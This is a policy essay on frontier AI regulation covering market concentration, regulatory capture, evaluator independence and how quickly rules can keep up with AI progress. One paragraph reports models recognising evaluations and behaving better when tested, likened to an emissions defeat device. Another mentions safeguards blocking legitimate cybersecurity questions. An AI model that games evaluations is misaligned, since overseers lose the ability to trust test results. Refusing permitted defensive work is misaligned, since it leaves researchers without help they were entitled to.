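Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used through 2018 for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. They connected through a French address so that the sites would treat them as European users. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the sites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. The market had also become 17% more concentrated, because sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook. The law very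 likely caused the fall in use, since three-quarters of it came within a two-day window of the deadline.

By the end of 2018 both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where use was still 6% lower and concentration about 6% higher. The law's effect may have lasted longer than this recovery suggests, because websites had been adding suppliers for more than a decade and that growth could have hidden a lasting loss. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have become less careful about complying when they saw that nobody was enforcing the rules. Stricter enforcement might have favoured the large suppliers for longer.

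Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large supplier because it expects that supplier to comply better and keep it out of legal trouble. Customers could prefer large AI developers for the same reason, even if the law exempts small ones. A bank, for example, might choose a model that an official evaluator has examined over one from a start-up that was exempt from examination.

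GDPR did more harm to mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The loss of new apps mattered more, because developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

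Janßen and colleagues estimate that GDPR would eventually cut the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%, leaving aside any gain in privacy. The figure comes from an economic model in a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. The law applied to any app that handled Europeans' data, wherever its developer was based, so few unaffected apps were available for comparison. New apps had also begun to arrive more slowly before the law took effect in May 2018. The researchers think developers were anticipating the law, and found a similar fall in new apps in Apple's store, but something else in the app business may have contributed.

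GDPR covered hobbyists as well as corporations, while the American frontier AI laws put most of their duties on a handful of companies. The American laws are therefore unlikely to drive out many small developers. Europe's experience is mainly a reason to keep the exemptions for small developers.

### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as the process or result by which regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interest, because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Unequal costs that arise by accident, such as through a regulator's honest mistake, are therefore not capture, even if they enrich a company.

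The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies want favours such as limits on new competitors, and politicians want votes and money. A few firms with a lot at stake also organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake. If a rule earns five firms an extra $200 million each and costs 100 million households $10 each, the firms will lobby for it and hardly any household will bother to object.

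Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that such firms often have sincere allies. In his example, Baptists campaign for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. The American Conservative applied the comparison to frontier AI developers in its attack on Amodei's proposals.

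On Stigler's view, a developer's support for a rule is a reason to suspect that the rule serves the developer. Yandle's example is more compatible with a useful law, since a rule can enrich some of its supporters and still achieve what the sincere ones want. The bootleggers are most likely to influence the details of the law, because they benefit from a ban on legal Sunday sales but not from a law that stops people drinking on Sundays.

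Stigler also thought that one could infer a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this shortcut, because every regulation benefits someone and a search for winners will always find some. Before calling a rule captured, they want evidence of three things:

- a definite account of the public interest, which critics could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
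- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

An 1892 letter that scholars have often cited as proof of regulatory capture is only suggestive, because it contains nothing more than a prediction. In it, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to adopt the railways' point of view as it grew older.

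New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture "exceptionally demanding" and says that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that their definition may miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are the more common error.

They also distinguish weak from strong capture. Suppose a rule would prevent $10 billion of harm at a cost of $3 billion, a net benefit of $7 billion. If lobbying reduces that benefit by $4 billion, the capture is weak, and the public still gains $3 billion. If lobbying reduces it by $8 billion, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the rule. Evidence of some capture therefore does not by itself show that a country should do without the regulation.

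### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

Companies can capture a regulator to tighten rules and keep newcomers out, or to weaken rules that bind them. Moss and Carpenter call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture" in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, and think it is probably now much more common than attempts to build barriers against competitors. The failures at Davis-Besse, at Fukushima and in the FAA's delegation to Boeing all involved too little enforcement, not rules that shut out rivals.

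When incumbents tighten a rule, it may still make the remaining firms safer, but customers have fewer suppliers and may pay more. Incumbents can also weaken a rule, which can put every developer on equal terms but leave the public unprotected. A company can try to do both by supporting requirements that take a large legal department to meet but never delay a launch.

Most of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried that the industry would bring about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted the interviews in January and February 2024, mainly with people in American government, universities and policy groups. They did not contact anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

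Two of those three doubted that it was happening. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. This is still a good point, since $50 million would add only 5% to that cost. The other said developers were not yet seeking barriers because they did not yet have a successful AI business. That reason no longer applies to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

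A former congressional staffer described a subtler motive, which is that a large company may want the law to copy its existing practices so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to spend money to comply. SB 53 fits this description only partly. Many of Anthropic's competitors already did what the bill required, so Anthropic can't have expected it to burden them much.

Wei and colleagues also asked how companies exert influence. The most common answers were agenda-setting (15 interviews) and direct advocacy (13). Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. A company can do this by publishing a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers later use as a model. The former staffer added that companies like to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage.

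Influence over academic research came up in ten interviews, and control of information, such as withholding facts about a model's training, came up in nine. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews are too few to measure how common any tactic is, and they took place before any state had passed a frontier AI law.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, judge the industry more harshly, but the influence they describe also mostly favours weaker regulation. They most often found claims that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Companies use such claims to argue for fewer rules, which would not help them exclude competitors.

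Other industries may also try to capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers to competition in recent decades, though large ones have often used existing regulation to their advantage. It predicts pressure from groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, healthcare businesses and media companies. Accountants, for example, could press a safety regulator to delay a safe model because it competes with them.

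### The dispute over Anthropic's proposals

The argument about Anthropic's motives intensified in the summer of 2026. In July the regulatory adviser Eric Miller claimed in *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wanted, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules. In August Sacks repeated his accusation on the podcast *All-In*. According to Kahn, Sacks said that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors.

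Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He said that many of the rules it supports exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and a handicap against China.

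OpenAI also became a target when it asked for mandatory rules in September. Critics close to the White House said the companies wanted to protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. When Amodei set out his principles for a federal law on 30 November, he again aimed them at companies at or near the frontier.

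#### Small firms

Amodei's answer is convincing for small firms. Miller's ten-person start-up would almost certainly fall below the size thresholds in Anthropic's June framework. The companies that would have to comply include OpenAI and Google, which can afford it as easily as Anthropic can, so Anthropic is not the only company that could meet the rules.

But exempting small firms does not prevent large ones from colluding. The American Conservative recalls that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations during the Great Depression to keep prices high, and his plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees. The magazine argues that a slowdown would let the leading AI companies spend less on training without fear that a more ambitious rival would overtake them.

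The danger is greatest if the companies agree on the limits among themselves, under the antitrust waiver Amodei requested in September. It is smaller if an authority sets the limits and exempt firms can still catch up, because the leaders would then lose part of their lead by slowing down. If Sacks is right that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier, a rule that slows only those two should make the market more competitive, at least until another company gets close enough for the rule to cover it.

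#### Firms growing towards the threshold

The exemptions help a firm less when it is about to outgrow them. Suppose a developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and must pay the $50 million once its revenue reaches $500 million. Just below the threshold it earns almost $100 million. To earn as much after paying for compliance, it would need $750 million in revenue. The developer might limit its sales to stay exempt, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department.

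Lawmakers could soften this jump by phasing in the duties over several years, or by charging each firm for official testing in proportion to its revenue. A phase-in would reduce safety somewhat, since a fast-growing firm might have a dangerous model before it had to test it fully. Revenue-based fees would avoid that problem, but they would not shorten a compulsory delay.

According to NDTV, OpenAI would tie the duties to a model's capabilities instead of its developer's size. The same rules would then apply to equally dangerous models. But a small firm with one very capable model might have to pay the full $50 million, so small developers need financial help more under a rule based on capability than under one based on revenue.

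Companies can also lobby over the thresholds. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry efforts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so it would cover fewer models. A high threshold may therefore protect start-ups, exempt a large company, or do both.

#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are the hardest case for Amodei's reply. He said in August that he wanted to "leave room" for them while dealing with their particular risks. Size thresholds would exempt many of their developers. But even under identical rules, a large developer of open models would find some duties much harder to meet than Anthropic would.

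Anthropic can withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by retraining it. A regulator that could not reverse a release would have good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety beforehand. That stricter test would favour companies that sell closed models, whether or not they had lobbied for it.

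The extra burden is justified only to the extent that open release adds danger, and open models also have safety benefits. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face used the open model GLM to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its cybersecurity questions. A regulator that counted the risks of open models but ignored such uses would give closed developers an advantage that safety did not require. The regulator could limit this advantage by comparing how much each kind of model helps attackers and defenders, and restricting an open model only where the added danger is serious.

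#### Whether the accusation is proven

Nobody can yet show, by Carpenter and Moss's standard, that Anthropic has captured federal AI regulation, because Congress has not passed the rules the company wants. The accusation is a prediction, like Olney's letter about the railway commission. The strong version of the accusation, that only Anthropic could comply with the rules, doesn't fit the published proposals. Anthropic would more plausibly gain from a law based on its own practices, since it would have less to change than a competitor that works differently.

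That advantage would not make the law harmful. Kahn accepts that restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but he points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that diners are better off with the rules. Far fewer firms will compete in frontier AI, with or without regulation, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. The comparison still shows that unequal compliance costs must be weighed against the harm a rule prevents.

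### Who designs the oversight

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different objection, that it is a mistake to let an industry design its own oversight, however good its leaders' intentions. He believes Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but he expects Amodei to revise his proposals whenever they get in Anthropic's way.

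Size thresholds do not answer the objection that safety rules could copy one developer's mistakes. Anthropic wants the government to require the kinds of tests and audits that Anthropic has already adopted. If those practices miss an important danger, a law based on them would make every developer miss it too. The law would still put competitors on equal terms, and Anthropic could still truthfully say that it had asked for regulation.

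*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek advice from companies with an interest in the outcome. But an agency that refused this advice might write rules that are useless or impossible to follow.

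An agency can rely on company information without being captured. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that even a well-intentioned regulator of a complex industry may have to make concessions to get the information it needs. The result can look like favouritism but still be better for the public than a complete ban or no regulation. The agency is in a stronger position if its own experts can check what the companies tell it.

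### The independence of evaluators

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would provide that check. He points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without such backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. This is a strong criticism of Anthropic's voluntary offer, but it has less force against the law Amodei wants, which would make evaluators compulsory.

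Even under a law, an evaluator that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois rule on auditors' fees does not remove this reason, because the developer still decides whom to hire next year. An auditor that earns $10 million a year from one developer risks losing $50 million over five years if it writes a report the developer dislikes.

The American Conservative reports that METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, says it takes no money from AI companies. Such a policy would remove the pressure of fees, but METR still depends on developers for access. SE Gyges, a critic whom Karpf quotes, argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. The same is true of any evaluator, however honest, that works under a voluntary commitment. A law could solve this by allowing only the regulator to remove an evaluator.

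The pay gap between evaluators and developers' staff also creates a difficulty. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at the company. An evaluator who hopes to be hired may soften a report without being asked. If good evaluators keep leaving, those who remain will also be less able to challenge the developer's engineers.

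Government staff face the same temptation. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the industry would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Small companies recruit former officials too. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, who co-founded the French start-up Mistral after holding a senior government post and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from duties under the EU's AI Act. Here a newcomer tried to weaken the rules, which is the reverse of what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing.

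### Safeguards against capture

Public funding would stop evaluators from depending on the companies they assess, and it would be cheap. Ten evaluators at each of six developers, paid $400,000 each, would cost $24 million a year in salaries, which is less than 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue alone. The government could raise the money through a levy on covered developers, proportional to their revenue, and pay the evaluators itself. Legislators would have to accept salaries far above normal government pay and protect the budget from a later president or Congress that wanted less scrutiny.

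If the regulator assigned evaluators, developers could no longer look for the most lenient one. Anthropic has suggested random assignment only for the most serious cases. Using it for every required evaluation would prevent developers from choosing lenient evaluators in the remaining cases, provided there were enough qualified evaluators. The regulator would have to check for conflicts of interest before each assignment. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, so a term of two or three years might work better than a new team every year.

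The law could bar evaluators and senior officials from working for a developer they had assessed until two years after they left their posts. This would reduce the temptation to favor a developer in the hope of a future job. Much of what they knew about the developer's models would be out of date after two years, which would make the limit effective but would also discourage good candidates from becoming evaluators. Salaries would have to be higher to compensate.

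Moss and Carpenter report that agencies with strong in-house expertise have resisted pressure better. One of their contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, compared three American public health agencies with the federal bureau that regulates firearms. The health agencies had built scientific competence and were more independent of the industries they regulated than the bureau was of gun dealers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the gun industry also has unusually strong political support.

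Dividing responsibility between several agencies can also help, because a company has to win over more than one. But McCarty's work suggests this could backfire in a complex field. If the government can recruit only 50 people who understand frontier models, two agencies with 25 each may depend more on the companies than one agency with all 50.

Published findings let outsiders judge the evaluators as well as the developers. If one evaluator passes every model and others often find problems, journalists and researchers can ask why. Publicity also affects regulators. Moss and Carpenter describe research finding that mine safety officials enforced the rules more aggressively after widely reported disasters. An AI agency would have to withhold details that could help an attacker, but it could still publish each evaluator's main conclusions and any disagreement with the developer.

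The right to challenge a rule gives people outside the industry a way to act on what they learn. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments from anyone, which makes it harder for companies to shape the rule unnoticed. Courts can later strike down a rule that lacks a good basis, but Moss and Carpenter note that they can do so only after the rule is adopted, and only if someone with the legal right to sue does so.

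An agency that has become too lenient may do harm by failing to act, such as by not blocking a dangerous model. Two other contributors to their book, Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, want the White House office that reviews regulations to examine agencies' inaction as well. An AI law could also let state governments or public interest groups demand a written explanation when an evaluator finds a serious risk and the agency does nothing. Developers would also have the right to challenge the agency, so the law would need short deadlines for court decisions to keep them from delaying a ban with long cases.

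## Whether rules can keep pace with AI development

A regulator that no company has captured can still enforce the wrong rule, because the technology may have changed since legislators wrote it. This is a particular problem for the argument that binding rules relieve competitive pressure. A law that aims only to protect people keeps much of its value when a new danger appears, just as a seat belt law still saves lives after drivers start to look at their phones. But firms under competitive pressure save time wherever the rules let them, as Boeing did with pilot training. If the rules cover only old dangers, firms can still gain an advantage over one another by neglecting new ones.

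Suppose a law makes every developer spend $20 million testing whether its models can help someone make a poison, and a cheap filter later makes the test pointless. By then, the worst danger is that AI agents will break into other companies' computers, and no law requires the four-week test for that. Every developer still has to pay for the old test, so it puts none of them at a disadvantage. But a developer that also runs the new test launches four weeks later than a rival that skips it, just as it would without a law.

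The two-firm example gives the same result. In its first version, a firm gains 20 by being fast if its rival is careful and 15 if its rival is fast. If an outdated test costs each firm 5 whether it is fast or careful, every payoff falls by 5, but the gains from being fast stay at 20 and 15, so both firms have as much reason to hurry as before.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have kept private cars out of its centre, but few people foresaw the traffic and fumes. By 1960 many residents had bought homes they could reach only by car.

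Amodei cites the dilemma to explain why he did not ask for strict rules in 2023 and 2024, and he offers evidence from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that when the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list at all. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times.

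The 95% looks like an illustration rather than a measurement, and a company that dislikes detailed rules has a reason to stress the problem. But Amodei was admitting a failure in a policy that Anthropic's own experts wrote and could change whenever they liked. Legislators usually know less about the technology and take longer to correct mistakes. Flexibility also has a drawback, since the freedom to rewrite the policy let Anthropic drop its pledge to pause.

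The second half of the dilemma applies most strongly to open-weight models, because their developers can't recall them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. A developer that followed that advice would offer a new model through its own servers for some time before letting anyone download it.

### The speed of models and the speed of rules

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview two months after that, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In autumn 2026, the company's frontier releases came seven weeks apart, on 22 September and 9 November. It builds models even faster than it releases them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October.

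The models are also improving faster than before. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the Anthropic figure may overstate the industry's acceleration. But *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures.

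Rules move much more slowly:

| Rule | Starting point | End point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | Postponed start, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| US licensing rule for new reactor types (Part 53) | Law ordering the rule, January 2019 | Entry into force, April 2026 | 7 years 3 months |
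| California's SB 53 | Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Entry into force, January 2026 | 1 year 3 months |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published an amending law, the AI Omnibus, that postponed them to 2 December 2027. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* says the change came "at the very last minute". For high-risk systems inside other products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL explains that the EU wanted technical standards, guidelines and national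 authorities in place before enforcement began.

The postponement did not affect the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. But it shows how delaying a rule can penalise careful firms. A company that paid to comply by August 2026 spent money that a less diligent rival could keep for another 16 months. If firms expect deadlines to move, the slowest to prepare gains an advantage, and careful firms bear a relative cost until the rule binds their rivals too.

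The American rule for new reactor types took even longer. The NRC had designed its existing rules for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and a January 2019 law required it to write a framework for other designs. That framework, Part 53, was the first rewrite of the licensing rules in three decades, according to Marshall and Camacho (2026), in *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*. American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the agency still finished more than a year before its legal deadline. In January 2019 OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-2, which often became incoherent within a page, and by the time Part 53 took effect, Anthropic had built Mythos Preview.

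Part 53 also shows that an outdated rule can be too strict. Ho Nieh of the NRC said that the old rules dated from a time when the agency knew less about reactors and had weaker tools for judging their safety, and he described the change as removing friction. A rule written for one design can burden a newcomer whose design is safer. However, Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains that companies may still use the older routes instead. If an AI regulator also kept its old rules as an option, each developer could pick whichever set cost it less.

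Rules do not always take so long. California's SB 53 took effect 15 months after the governor vetoed SB 1047, though it moved quickly partly because it lets each developer write its own safety framework. An authority that already has the powers it needs can act even faster. The FAA, for example, grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. Legislators who can't predict the next danger could therefore grant an authority general powers in advance and leave the details until later.

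### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

A threshold of 10^26 training operations, as in SB 53, lets developers tell in advance whether a law will cover them. For most language models, the number of operations is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training. A model with 1 trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer chooses N and D before training begins, and an inspector can check them against records of how the company used its chips.

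But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and the relation between them changes. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 will take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, and the threshold will no longer cover it. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or make a system more capable without adding to the training total by giving a finished model longer to reason or running many copies together.

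METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic, The Indian Express reports. The pace of improvement changed without a matching change in training compute, which the law uses to set its threshold. As chips become cheaper, the threshold will also become too broad, covering ordinary models that pose little danger.

In September 2025, Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point". Nine months later, its framework for federal legislation combined a threshold of 10^25 with tests of revenue or research spending. The lower threshold would cover more of the efficient models, but the financial tests would still exempt a small company that built a dangerous model.

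### Tests that predict harm

Even if legislators could amend a law overnight, they would still have trouble measuring risk. A rule that bars unsafe models from release needs a test that predicts harm, and AI has no equivalent of the failure rates that engineers measure for aircraft parts.

Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 8 of them but also fails 9 of the 90 safe ones. The authority blocks 17 models, more than half of them safe, and lets 2 dangerous ones through. A developer whose safe model fails may fall weeks behind a rival whose dangerous model passes. The same rule applies to both, but the test's errors put the first developer at a disadvantage unrelated to safety.

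Testing is also becoming more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities a model needs for AI research are getting harder to measure. A test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one when both solve nearly every task, and researchers need time to write harder tasks. Tests can also miss abilities that users may later bring out by prompting the model better or connecting it to tools the testers did not have.

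A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Since about 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported that leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and sometimes mention it in their written reasoning. In some experiments, the models behaved better when they recognised the test. Volkswagen's engineers designed software for its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, but an AI model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. More realistic tests should help, but a model that passes them may still have recognised them without showing it.

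Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in developers' own assessments too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR objected to the report's reliance on a staff survey, because the group's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so neither it nor METR's review applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had developed in the meantime.

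METR's later study of Anthropic's pace shows how much a result can depend on the method. Staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet METR's main estimate was that models were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law required a pause once progress reached 1.5 times its old rate, Anthropic could be above or below the limit depending on how the analyst handled the scores.

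Outsiders also cannot fully check the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. A regulator with legal access could see such evidence in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

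### Rules that can change

Legislators can reduce the lag by letting an agency revise a threshold. The European Commission may change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law, and may apply the same rules to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature. But agency procedures are also slow. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its proposal for Part 53, a licensing rule for nuclear reactors, on 31 October 2024, and the rule took effect 18 months later.

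A duty based on capability would apply once a model could do something dangerous, however little computing its developer used, so it would still work as training methods improved. But it would depend on the tests just described and on agreement about what its terms mean. Anthropic's own policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. After METR's study appeared in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic has since said that it meets the threshold, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). A legal duty that worked this way might begin only after the model had been speeding up research for weeks.

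Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more flexible system called regulatory markets. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and every developer would have to hire one. For example, the government might require that a model not enable an amateur to make a dangerous virus. One private regulator might check this with written questions and another with laboratory trials, and each could change its method without waiting for a new law. Amodei's June proposal includes this approach as an option. California's SB 813 would have adopted part of the approach on a voluntary basis.

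Competition between private regulators could produce better tests, but it could also undo the uniformity that premise 3 requires. If one regulator requires two weeks of testing and another requires six, a developer gains a month by hiring the first. Regulators that want customers have a reason to be lenient, as do auditors whom developers pay. The government could revoke a lenient regulator's licence, but to find out that dangerous models were passing, it would still need a way to measure danger, at least well enough to check the regulators' work.

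Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. A regulator that learns of several small break-ins by AI agents can add a test before a large break-in happens. This works when small accidents give warning of bigger ones, as they often do in aviation, but not if the first serious incident is a catastrophe, or if the law defines an incident so narrowly that developers need not report the warning signs.

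A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to review old requirements, but useful ones can also lapse if legislators deadlock. In September 2025, an American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed because Congress did not renew it in time. An approaching expiry date would also give AI developers a reason to delay expensive safety work that the law might soon stop requiring their rivals to do. A safer design would keep existing duties in force until legislators replaced them, but still require the agency to publish a review every year.

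### Slowing the technology

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would slow the technology rather than speed up rulemaking. He argues in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

METR thinks AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%, though it calls this a guess. If so, a waiting period would address the main cause of the acceleration but do little about progress from human researchers or more computing power.

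The length of the wait also matters for a regulator. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's pace of development. A 60-day wait that started when they did would have ended before they finished, while a 90-day wait would have left them nearly two weeks to spare. Both are far too short to pass a statute, so a waiting period can give evaluators time to use a regulator's powers only if legislators have already granted those powers.

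The agency could extend the wait under Amodei's plan, which would help if a test gave a worrying result. But if it extended the wait whenever its evaluators were behind schedule, its staff shortage would delay developers. Delaying one developer more than another would also change their relative positions.

### The cost of discretion

If officials can change the rules quickly, developers may find it hard to plan. A company that doesn't know which tests it will face in six months can't hire the right staff or promise customers a launch date. Companies may then put off safety work until they know what the law will require.

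A quick change can also treat competitors unequally by accident. Suppose a regulator announces on 1 February that every model released from 1 March must first pass a six-week test. A developer ready on 27 February avoids the test, while a rival ready on 2 March launches in mid-April. Longer notice would give both more time to rush out a release before the rule applies. The regulator could instead require developers to put models already on sale through the new test by the same date. The NRC's limits on new requirements for existing reactors protect owners who have invested for decades, but a developer that will replace its model within months has a much weaker claim to such protection.

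Favouritism is the more serious risk. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department may have had good grounds, but without a stated standard, rivals could not tell how to avoid a similar order, or outsiders whether another company would be treated the same way. A developer under such an order loses customers that its competitors can keep, so unexplained orders can create the competitive disadvantage that a binding rule is supposed to remove.

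Amodei would limit the power to block models to the four risks in Anthropic's June framework and add protections against political favouritism. The danger of favouritism is smaller when an agency uses its discretion to update a test for every covered developer than when it singles out one company. When the agency has to act against a single model, it could publish the standard it applied and the evidence it can safely release. In an emergency it could act first, provided the order lapsed after a month unless a court extended it. A developer could still lose much of its lead during a month under a mistaken order.

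## Developers and countries outside the rules

A law that puts the same duty on every firm it covers can still leave those firms at a disadvantage to rivals it doesn't cover. Premise 5 therefore requires a rule to reach every competitor that matters. An AI law may miss firms that are too small, models that anyone can download and run, or developers working under another government.

### Firms below a threshold

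A bank waiting for a large developer to finish a six-week test may instead sign with an exempt firm whose model is nearly as good, and never return to the large developer. The American state laws limit this shift, because an exempt firm that wins enough such customers will soon earn $500 million a year, which brings it under the main duties.

SB 53's revenue test is a poor fit for a company that has investors and no customers. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory without a product, at $32 billion. A company like that could train a frontier model and still escape most of SB 53's duties. Anthropic's June framework would cover it once it spent $1 billion a year on AI research, which would close most of this gap.

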